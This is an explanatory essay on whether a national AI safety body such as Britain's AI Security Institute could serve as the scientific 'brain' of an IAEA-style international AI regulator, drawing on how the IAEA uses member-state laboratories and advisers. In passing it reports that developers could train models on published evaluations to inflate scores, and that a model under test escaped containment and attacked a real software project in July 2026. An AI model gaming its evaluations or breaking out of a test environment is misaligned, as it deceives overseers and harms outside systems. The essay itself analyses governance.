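# A national AI safety body as scientific adviser to an international AI regulator modelled on the IAEA

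## What national AI safety bodies and the IAEA do

An international regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) would have authority over the development of advanced AI in many countries, but no such body exists. People who propose one often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI regulator would need someone to supply knowledge that few governments have, such as how capable a given AI system is and whether its safeguards work.

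In *A New National Purpose* (June 2023), the former British prime minister Tony Blair and the former foreign secretary William Hague proposed that Britain set up a national laboratory, with the working name Sentinel, that would aim to become the "brain" of an international AI regulator modelled on the IAEA. That month, the UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but said that only member states could create it, as TRT World reported. A month earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had suggested that such an agency could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power.

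Interest in the idea has continued. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than thirty countries, led by Finland and Norway, backed a declaration urging states to explore whether the world needs a new AI institution. *Look to the Skies* (2026), a survey of the debate, covers both proposals and argues that aviation is a better model than nuclear energy.

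### Models, testers and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when Blair and Hague wrote, but it is now far behind the most capable models.

A national AI safety body is a state-funded organisation that researches and tests advanced AI. The AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the British government, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on frontier AI.

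These bodies depend on access that companies grant them. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The British institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But it cannot impose decisions on governments or companies, as Marta Granados Hernández points out in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

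They use this access mainly to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might set a model a series of hacking tasks, or try to talk it out of refusing to help with a dangerous experiment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers two years of such work on cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. Granados Hernández writes that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them had fixes by the time of release.

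The UK government acknowledges in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's evaluations have limits. The tests measure abilities under controlled conditions. They do not predict the future or assess the risk that AI poses in the real world today. A regulator has to make decisions about that risk, so someone must work out what the test results imply about it.

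### The IAEA

Nuclear scientists called for international control of their field as early as 1944, according to the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*. The first large attempt at such control, the American Baruch plan of 1946, would have punished the illegal possession of atomic bombs, but it left open when the United States would destroy its own. The Soviet Union believed the plan would give the United States a monopoly and vetoed it in the Security Council. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the McMahon Act restricted other countries' access to American nuclear information, also in 1946.

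In the "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower assumed instead that other states would learn the secret sooner or later. So he proposed, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), that the nuclear powers hand over weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new agency, which could share them with other countries for uses such as agriculture. In October 1956, 81 nations approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute. The IAEA's *History* dates the agency's official birth to 29 July 1957, when the United States ratified the Statute.

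The IAEA gained its 182nd member, Timor-Leste, in September 2026, according to Mehr News Agency's *70th regular session of IAEA GC kicks off in Vienna*. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The conference approves the budget and elects most of the 35-state Board of Governors, which steers the agency between conferences. The IAEA Statute reserves Board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and for the most advanced member of any region not represented among those ten. None of these members has a veto. The Board appoints the Director General, who heads the staff, or secretariat, to a four-year term with the conference's approval. Rafael Grossi currently holds the post.

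Two of the Statute's staff rules matter for who supplies the science. The Director General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, which protects their independence. The agency must also keep its permanent staff to a minimum. It has had its own laboratories in Austria and Monaco since 1961, but it also relies on its members' national laboratories.

The agency's three jobs bind states to very different degrees. Under promotion, which binds no state, the agency trains specialists, shares technology and helps with projects when a state asks. At the 2026 General Conference, Grossi spoke of cancer experts who assist and train oncologists in Africa (Global Issues, *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*, 2026).

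The IAEA must apply its safety standards, which are rules for protecting health, life and property, to its own operations. A state has to apply them only when it uses materials, equipment or services that the agency has provided. A state that builds a power station without such help can choose whether to adopt the standards, and its own national regulator is responsible for the safety of its reactors.

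Safeguards, the measures for checking that states use nuclear material only as they have declared, originally worked in much the same way. Under the Statute, the agency could check the projects it assisted, but it could check other nuclear activities only if the states concerned asked it to. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect on 5 March 1970 according to KEYT's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, changed this by requiring every state that joins without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. These agreements are based on a document numbered INFCIRC/153, as NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* explains. The duty to accept inspectors thus comes from a treaty that states chose to join and the agreement that each then signed, and the agency has no general authority over other states.

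Governments make the enforcement decisions at the IAEA. An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board confirms the breach, it calls on the state to correct it and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state refuses, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. Any harsher penalty is up to the Security Council or individual states.

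The IAEA can lose even its access to sites. Grossi told the 2026 General Conference that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran after renewed attacks on the country in late February. According to Mehr News Agency, they had made only one on-site inspection there in the six months before the conference, at the Bushehr power plant in June.

If a regulator is a body with legal power to set binding rules, grant or refuse permission, or order corrections, the IAEA is a regulator of the projects it assists. It approves the design of their facilities and can require health and safety measures. It does not regulate the nuclear industry as a whole, and it does not license commercial power stations. OpenAI's suggestion that an IAEA for AI could restrict deployment therefore goes well beyond what the IAEA does.

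### Access in return for checks

The Statute turns Eisenhower's offer into a procedure. A state that wants help with a nuclear project applies to the Board, which considers, among other things, whether the project is technically feasible, whether its safety standards are adequate and whether the state can get what it needs by itself. If the Board approves, the state signs an agreement not to use the help for any military purpose and to accept safeguards. The agency can then demand operating records and send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need for their checks. If the state breaks the terms and doesn't correct the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can stop the help and take its materials back.

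States accepted inspection in return for fuel, equipment and training that many could not easily get on their own. The NPT widened this exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards, and the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. But a threat to withdraw help has less effect on a state with its own uranium, reactors and engineers.

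An AI agency would also need something to offer. Eisenhower could offer uranium because governments held it, but private companies own most frontier models. Blair and Hague suggested using the market instead. Companies would have to conduct Sentinel's evaluations before supplying models above a certain capability level to participating governments. That gives some leverage over companies that want those customers, but much less over a state whose own companies can meet its needs.

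### Adviser, laboratory or regulator

The word "brain" runs together three roles that a national AI safety body could play for an international regulator.

- A scientific adviser gives the regulator findings and judgements but takes no binding decisions.
- A designated laboratory carries out tests on behalf of an international body that has approved it for the purpose.
- A regulator sets binding rules, grants or refuses permission, or orders corrections.

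An adviser, a laboratory and a regulator differ in the legal effect of their reporting that a model is dangerous. An adviser's report has no legal effect until someone else acts. A laboratory's result may trigger a legal consequence, but only under a rule that others have made. A regulator can act on its own finding.

Blair and Hague wanted one body, Sentinel, to be a trusted source of advice, evaluate companies' models and, within five years, "form the international regulatory function". The IAEA separates these roles within the organisation. Its inspectors report, and its Board, on which governments sit, decides. The UK AI Security Institute is currently an adviser that runs its own tests, and no international body has designated it as a laboratory.

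An AI regulator would need at least six kinds of technical work, which fall to the three roles as follows.

| Task | What it involves | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Setting danger thresholds | Fixing the level of ability at which extra rules begin | Scientific adviser proposes, regulator adopts |
| Designing tests | Choosing what to measure and how | Scientific adviser |
| Running tests | Applying an agreed test to a particular model | Designated laboratory |
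| Interpreting results | Judging what a score means for danger outside the test | Scientific adviser |
| Forecasting | Estimating when models will reach a given ability | Scientific adviser |
| Training inspectors | Teaching the regulator's staff what to look for | Scientific adviser |

Thresholds need two entries because setting one requires both a measurement and a judgment about acceptable risk. Scientists can measure how much a model helps a novice who wants to make a pathogen, but somebody with a political mandate has to decide how much help is too much.

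Forecasting can also lead to a role beyond advice. Blair and Hague imagined Sentinel assessing whether superintelligent capabilities were likely within two years, and then helping to coordinate a slowdown. The assessment would be advice, but helping to coordinate a slowdown would be advice only while everyone remained free to refuse.

If a safety body publishes all its tests, developers can train future models on them, and a good score will then prove little. Blair and Hague therefore expected Sentinel to keep some tests private. But other governments cannot easily check a test they are not allowed to see, so they have to place more trust in whichever country runs the laboratory.

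In practice the lines would blur further. Suppose that a rule bars the release of any model that fails a certain test. The people who design the test then settle much of the outcome, and a regulator with no scientists of its own would find it hard to overrule them. An adviser can come to decide a great deal without any legal power at all. This is why it matters who fills the post, and the main proposals give five different answers:

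- Blair and Hague would have one national laboratory grow into the regulator's brain.
- A network of national institutes could share the advisory work, perhaps for an agency like the one that Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to harmonise and monitor domestic regimes.
- The international agency could employ its own scientists and run its own laboratories, and so depend on no single member for its judgement.
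- Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs article on slowing the AI race, proposes a standard-setting body that, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno explains in *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, would certify states without sending international inspectors into companies.
- The world could do without a global regulator and divide the work, in the arrangement that Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes, among the UN as coordinator, standards bodies that write technical requirements, national governments that enforce the law and independent evaluators that verify compliance.

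## How the IAEA uses the scientists of its member states

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, by its own figures. Its staff is small, and it could not do this with its own scientists alone. Laboratories in its member states analyse most of the dust samples its inspectors collect, national programmes help to develop its equipment and train its inspectors, and a panel of outside experts advises the Director General. This is a working precedent for a national AI safety body that advises an international regulator, so it matters how the agency divides the work with its member states.

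### How much plutonium matters

Safeguards start with bookkeeping, which the agency calls material accountancy. The operator of a plant measures the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and stays. The state reports the figures to the agency, whose inspectors check them against the plant's records and their own measurements.

Inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy has to be before it matters. Their unit is the significant quantity, which the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for material lost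 during manufacture.

The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops and practised with substitute materials. Inspectors have to check a material more often if a state could convert it faster.

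At the end of each accounting period the operator takes stock and works out what is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

When the material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the answer should be zero, and any other result points to a mistake or a missing item. A plant that handles powders and liquids will almost never get zero, because each measurement is slightly off and some material stays in the pipes.

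Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium in stock, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, and 560 kg is found in stock at the end of the year. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

A discrepancy in a plant's plutonium accounts may be only measurement error. The IAEA expects a reprocessing plant to balance its accounts with an uncertainty of 1%, expressed as a standard deviation. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nobody has taken anything, the accounts will still be off by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

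A real loss of 80 kg could therefore pass for measurement error. If inspectors raise the alarm only when more than 132 kg is unaccounted for, which limits false alarms to one year in twenty, they would catch a loss of 80 kg only about a quarter of the time. A loss would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before they caught it 95% of the time. The 1% standard dates from the 1970s and a modern plant may well beat it, but to catch the loss of a single significant quantity that reliably, the plant would have to reduce its uncertainty to about 0.03%.

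Taking stock more often makes a sudden removal easier to detect. In one month about 667 kg would pass through the plant, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But a state that removed a little every month would still be hard to catch, because a small constant bias in the plant's instruments would produce the same pattern. Accountancy alone cannot rule out the loss of 80 kg a year from a plant of this size.

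### Seals and cameras

The agency therefore backs up its accounts with containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, containers and seals that stop anyone from reaching or moving material unnoticed, and surveillance means observation by inspectors, cameras or other recording devices. In the plant above, inspectors could seal the store of finished plutonium, film the doors and put radiation detectors at the exits. Anyone removing 8 kg would have to get past these as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

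Seals also save work, because an inspector who finds a seal intact can rely on the earlier measurement without opening the container. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the digital cameras, electronic seals and monitoring systems in the field were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025.

Someone may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors who find a broken one have to measure the contents again to learn whether any material is missing. Inspectors can use seals and cameras to decide where to look, but they still depend on good measurements.

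### From a cotton cloth to a result

Accounts, seals and cameras cover the places that a state has declared. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in several states, the agency needed better ways to find what a state had left out of its reports. One way was to look for the tiny particles that work with uranium or plutonium leaves on walls and equipment. Laboratories can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

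*Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (Wagman, 2022) describes how inspectors collect samples in pairs. They first swipe their own clothing, so that analysts can later rule out particles the inspectors brought with them. One inspector then wipes a surface with a cotton cloth 10 cm square, which picks up millions of particles, while the other looks after the clean equipment. Each cloth goes into its own plastic bag, and all the bags go into a larger one. *Life cycle of a sample*, also by Wagman, explains that the inspectors deliver the package to the agency's laboratories by hand or send it by secure transport.

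At the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, staff give each sample a code that hides its origin and screen it for radioactivity. The agency's analysts then assign the sample to at least two laboratories and tell them what to look for.

The laboratories use two main methods. In bulk analysis, they dissolve the whole cloth and measure how much uranium and plutonium it holds and the average mix of isotopes, which takes three to four weeks. In particle analysis, they pick out single grains and measure the isotopes in each one, usually within a few days. If a site has mostly handled ordinary reactor fuel but also a little highly enriched uranium, bulk analysis would blend the two into one average, whereas particle analysis could reveal both.

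The laboratories upload their results to a secure database. Agency analysts can see whether the laboratories agree and compare the results with what the state has declared. If the cloth carries highly enriched uranium and the state has declared none, the agency asks the state about it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as second-hand equipment that was already contaminated.

### The laboratories

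Most of this analysis takes place outside the agency. In 2021, according to Wagman, inspectors collected over 470 environmental samples, and 16 external laboratories analysed about 80% of them. These laboratories belong to the Network of Analytical Laboratories, whose members the agency has formally approved. According to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, Seibersdorf can analyse no more than 20% of the environmental samples. But it analyses nearly all of the larger uranium and plutonium samples that inspectors take to check a plant's records of its nuclear material.

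By 2025 the network had 26 laboratories, in 13 countries and at the European Commission. The United States, Russia and China all take part, so rival powers analyse samples for the same agency. Seven of the members are American, including one that belongs to the armed forces, according to the Savannah River National Laboratory's page *Network of Analytical Laboratories*. Britain has two, according to its national nuclear laboratory (UKNNL, 2026). One is UKNNL's own laboratory in Preston, and the other is at AWE Aldermaston, which also works on Britain's nuclear warheads.

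A weapons establishment helps police the spread of weapons because few other places have the skills. The agency wrote in a letter to the University of Western Australia, whose laboratory joined the network in 2012, that few laboratories can provide the specialised methods it needs. Microscopy Australia, a network of Australian research facilities, quotes the letter.

Several precautions make it easier to trust the results. The codes prevent a laboratory from looking up which country a sample came from, although an experienced analyst might sometimes guess from the isotopes. Using at least two laboratories makes it harder for one to distort a result unnoticed. The agency approves each laboratory only for particular kinds of work. Savannah River, for example, is approved to analyse nuclear material and to supply reference materials, which are samples of known composition that other laboratories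 use to check their instruments. The agency also runs regular comparison exercises to see whether laboratories across the network produce results of the same quality.

The IAEA relies on its members for more than capacity. Its own laboratories at Seibersdorf use reference materials from the network, so the agency's measurements depend partly on standards that its members supply.

### Support programmes

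The IAEA's regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but the agency depends heavily on outside help to develop new capabilities, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Much of that help comes through Member State Support Programmes, through which states voluntarily give the agency money, equipment, expertise or access to their nuclear sites. The first programme began in 1977, and the IAEA's *Members States Support Programmes* lists 24 active ones.

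The equipment can be specialised. In the year to June 2025 the American programme handed over a system that measures uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants without an inspector present. The German programme delivered software for a handheld radiation detector. Sweden and Finland helped test a robot that floats on spent-fuel ponds and checks the fuel by its faint blue glow, and Australia supplied software to help the robot work more independently.

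A state that supplies an instrument could in principle tamper with it, or know its weaknesses. The agency therefore validates each instrument, has experts check it for security flaws and authorises it before inspectors rely on its results.

Support programmes also provide training. Inspectors need to practise in real nuclear plants, and the agency has none. In the same year it held 34 courses away from headquarters, mostly at members' nuclear facilities. States also send "cost-free experts", specialists who work in the agency's secretariat at no cost to it. The IAEA describes these postings as a way for states to build their own expertise too. The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021–2024* lists cost-free experts alongside new instruments and safeguards procedures. According to UKNNL, the British programme provided more than £5 million of support across over 35 tasks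 in those years.

Members can also influence the methods the agency uses to decide how closely to watch each country. Its staff identify the ways a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. The agency checks more often and more intensively for routes that take two years or less or involve more sensitive material. According to the IAEA, experts from the European Commission and 13 states, including Russia and the United States, helped design a model of a secret nuclear plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity of nuclear material. The agency uses the model when it assesses individual states, so the experts' estimates affect how often inspectors visit a country, although the experts do not make that decision.

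The agency sets the priorities for this work by publishing a list of the capabilities it most needs and a two-year plan for developing them. It also asks support programmes for help with specific tasks. Each government decides which requests to accept, and none has to commit itself from year to year. The agency can refuse instruments it does not want. Because it cannot make anyone pay for the ones it does want, a need that interests no government could go unmet for a long time.

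### A panel of experts

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), set up in 1975, advises the Director General on the safeguards system as a whole. The Director General selects up to 20 experts with the consent of their governments, and the group holds two plenary meetings a year, according to the IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus*. Its remit is technical, and its members serve in a personal capacity.

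In practice the group's members are not entirely detached from their governments. *SAGSI*, written by Carlson from Australia's safeguards office, describes the group as both a source of outside advice and a way for the agency to sound out governments. This makes the advice more useful, since a technically excellent proposal helps little if the major states will reject it. It also makes it harder to tell whether a member's objection is scientific or political, and outsiders cannot easily check because the group's online workspace is open only to members.

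SAGSI has contributed to some of the agency's most important reforms. *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (2014) credits it with an important role in formulating the Safeguards Criteria, which specified how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of plant. The group also helped with Programme 93+2, the agency's 1990s effort to get better at finding undeclared activities.

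Programme 93+2 shows the reach and limits of an adviser's influence. Some of the proposed measures fell within the agency's existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol binds only the states that bring it into force. By June 2025, 144 states had done so and 47 states with safeguards agreements had not.

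### Who makes the finding

A State Evaluation Group inside the agency brings together the evidence about a country. The IAEA's *State Evaluation Process* shows that a country officer leads each group. The members are staff of the Department of Safeguards. They consider the laboratory results alongside the state's own reports, inspectors' observations, satellite images, trade records and information from other governments, including intelligence whose reliability states sometimes dispute. Internal committees review the group's findings. The Director General reports the agency's conclusions to the Board once a year, and can raise a serious case sooner.

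According to an IAEA transcript, Grossi reminded the Board in 2025 that the agency had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. Laboratories can identify such particles, but the agency's staff judge what they imply about a state's past activities and whether its explanations are credible.

The network's members are thus designated laboratories. The support programmes act as advisers when they contribute methods and expertise. The experts on SAGSI are also advisers, though they serve as individuals. But the agency itself chooses where to take a sample and which laboratories receive it, and it makes the finding and reports it to the Board.

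The agency can keep control of outside work partly because its own scientists understand the work. They run their own laboratory, know what to ask of outside laboratories and can recognise a doubtful result.

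## One national laboratory as the regulator's brain

When the IAEA set the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, it could rely on physics that scientists already understood. AI has no comparable theory. Blair and Hague pointed out in 2023 that developers made progress mainly by tinkering and kept finding new abilities in models they had already built. In their words, "regulation is research; research is regulation", because a regulator could not settle the science before writing the rules and would have to keep doing research for as long as it regulated.

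### The case for starting with a laboratory

Few people in government could do this research. According to Blair and Hague, Britain's official advisers overlooked both the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its use in chatbots until ChatGPT made headlines. Most of the experts worked for AI companies. Many of those companies had behaved responsibly, but they were competing, and a government that learned about AI only from them would struggle to tell when they were wrong. The state therefore needed its own experts, who worked close to the frontier of AI research and had no commercial interest in what they found.

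Blair and Hague doubted that existing institutions could provide them. They wanted to wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and spend the money on Sentinel. Times Higher Education reported that the institute's director, Adrian Smith, called their comments ill-informed and argued that the Turing was the right body to advise the government. Both sides thought the government needed a trusted scientific adviser, but they disagreed about whether people outside the companies still knew enough to be one.

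Britain seemed a good place for the laboratory because Google DeepMind's headquarters had drawn talented researchers to London. Blair and Hague expected the American government to hesitate to do such research itself, and thought the European Union lacked the technical community for it. They also wanted Britain to act before other countries had agreed to anything, since a treaty might take years. One country can fund and open a laboratory on its own, then invite others to join once it has results to show.

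### The design

Sentinel would have had three objectives. The first was to find ways to examine, control and contain the most capable models while working out how to regulate them. The second was to keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge, so that Sentinel could give them reliable advice, but without advancing capabilities unless safety improved to match. The third was to look for alternatives to large language models that people could understand and control more easily. Blair and Hague thought companies were neglecting such alternatives because language models were easier to sell.

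Companies would first pledge to give Sentinel their code and other details of their models. If enough countries supported the approach, this could become a legal requirement, and international legislation could make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Until then, Sentinel could offer incentives such as public data for training new models.

Blair and Hague set four conditions, and expected the laboratory to fail if it missed any of them:

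- **Resources.** Sentinel would need enough money to work at the cutting edge. For comparison, they gave DeepMind's budget before its merger with Google's other AI team, which was about £1 billion a year. They thought it better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter globally.
- **Freedom of action.** It should be able to hire and spend as freely as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of ambitious research with its own legislation.
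- **Technical leadership.** A technical expert should run it, such as the leader of a frontier AI company.
- **Information security.** It must keep dangerous models from leaking to hostile actors, and contain any that might be dangerous in themselves.

Other countries could join without paying a premium, and Britain would promise not to use membership as leverage in unrelated negotiations. Blair and Hague had in mind Britain's trouble with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. They did not explain how members would vote or who would appoint the director, which a regulator, unlike a research partnership, must settle at the start.

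### Does the argument for an adviser support a regulator?

Blair and Hague wrote that Sentinel would "act in part as an advisory system for regulation". Their five-year aim was for it to form the international regulatory function, which might mean only that it would do a regulator's technical work. But if they meant that Sentinel would make the decisions, the aim goes further than their plan for Britain, where they wanted a separate AI regulator "in tandem with Sentinel".

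The lack of a settled theory is a good reason for scientists and rule-makers to work closely together, but a weaker reason to make them the same people. The best argument for combining the roles is speed. The UK government reported in 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, if a rule took two years to draft, those tasks would be about eight times as long by the time it took effect. A laboratory that could change the rules as soon as its tests showed a problem would avoid much of that delay.

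But a separate regulator could also act quickly if the law let it use scientific advice to update technical limits. In a merged body, the scientists who design a test would also apply it and punish those who fail it, so they would have little reason to look for flaws in it. With a separate regulator, the laboratory would at least have to persuade someone outside it that the test is sound.

The case for starting at once is much stronger for a laboratory than for a regulator, because Britain can fund research without anyone's permission but cannot give itself legal authority over companies in California or Beijing. Blair and Hague recognised this when they made compulsory access depend on international support. Sentinel could earn that support through good science, but other governments might value its advice and still refuse to obey it.

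Ignorance about AI does not settle when regulation should begin. Blair and Hague thought Britain could not wait. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, started from the same ignorance but asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. His answer was "not to rush to regulate", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025).

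### What Britain built

Britain built something similar to Sentinel, though not Sentinel itself. The government had announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce before Blair and Hague published their proposal. It was originally as much about developing and using AI in Britain as about safety. Blair and Hague wanted to keep the taskforce, have its head report directly to the prime minister, and create Sentinel as well.

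In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak in Downing Street. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government then turned the taskforce towards safety and chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth was a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build ever more powerful AI. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind.

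Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued much as Blair and Hague had that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better, and that the institute's evidence would lay the foundations for international governance. It also argued that the state should do some of the testing itself, because tests bearing on national security require secret knowledge that companies do not have.

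In early 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Parliament, ministers promised that the institute would work more closely with defence and cyber security bodies, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, objected that the institute now dealt only with security and left aside harms such as discrimination. That overstates the change, since the institute still studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI. But no statute defines its purpose, so ministers could change its direction without a new law.

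### How it compares with Sentinel

The institute is well funded compared with its peers, but not by the standard set for Sentinel. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. Blair and Hague's benchmark of £1 billion is about fifteen times the British figure. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even if all of that were added to a single year's budget, the institute would have less than a fifth of what DeepMind had before the merger.

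The comparison is a little unfair, because testing a model costs far less than building one. The institute has become influential on far less than £1 billion a year, which suggests that Blair and Hague overestimated how much money an adviser needs. Their third objective, inventing safer kinds of AI that could compete with language models, would have cost much more.

The institute has recruited well. According to Mint, it has more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut. Ritchie and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but said the institute moved as quickly as a technology start-up. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that its success was partly due to early political support and freedom to operate.

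The law does not protect that freedom as it protects ARIA's. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its independence depends on ministers' goodwill. The government once planned independence for another of its expert bodies, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but never granted it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that this made the centre less effective.

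The record on leadership is mixed. Hogarth had founded companies but had not led a frontier AI laboratory. The post of director has since changed hands quickly. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* as director after only a few months at the institute, and by September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) was writing to Henry de Zoete as director. The committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting.

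Outsiders know less about the institute's information security. Staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and companies' willingness to share unreleased models suggests they trust the institute to keep secrets. The institute's containment has failed at least once, in July 2026, when a model it was testing attacked a real software project.

The institute is also still at the first stage of Blair and Hague's plan for access, in which companies cooperate voluntarily. Foreign governments can interfere even with voluntary access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining some American models, and that the institute had resumed its tests by October.

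### Britain still has no frontier AI regulator

Labour won the July 2024 election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from the Society for Computers & Law, reports that the new government repeated this promise and said it would also give the institute a basis in statute, but it has done neither. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. A medical regulator, for example, would handle AI in medical devices, but nobody would license the underlying model.

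Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. The government has since become slightly more open to legislating, and in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it would "legislate wherever necessary". But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*) that the accompanying plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

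The institute stays out of such decisions, and the government said that the institute's 2025 trends report was not meant to recommend policy. Its advice can still influence policy a great deal. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement.

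### Should the institute become the regulator?

Some campaigners want the institute to become a regulator, as Blair and Hague imagined Sentinel might. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes giving it power to enforce safety standards. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes a similar suggestion on the grounds that the institute already has the expertise. A new regulator would have to compete for the same scarce specialists, and might end up relying on the institute anyway.

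The Tony Blair Institute, which had published the Sentinel proposal, took the opposite view in its 2024 paper. The paper said the AI Safety Institute should become legally independent but "should not become a regulator". It argued that companies cooperate with the safety institute as a technical body, much as they do with NIST in the United States, and might become guarded if its scientists could punish them. It therefore wanted the safety institute to develop tests and standards, monitor whether companies comply and publish its findings. Existing regulators, or ministers as a temporary measure, would impose any penalties, and a new regulator might eventually be necessary.

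The paper's several authors did not all agree with every point, and its contributors included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, companies that a regulator would oversee. It also dealt with British law, not a global agency. Still, its main objection applies at least as strongly to Sentinel, because a company wary of a British tester with British powers would have more to fear from one with worldwide powers.

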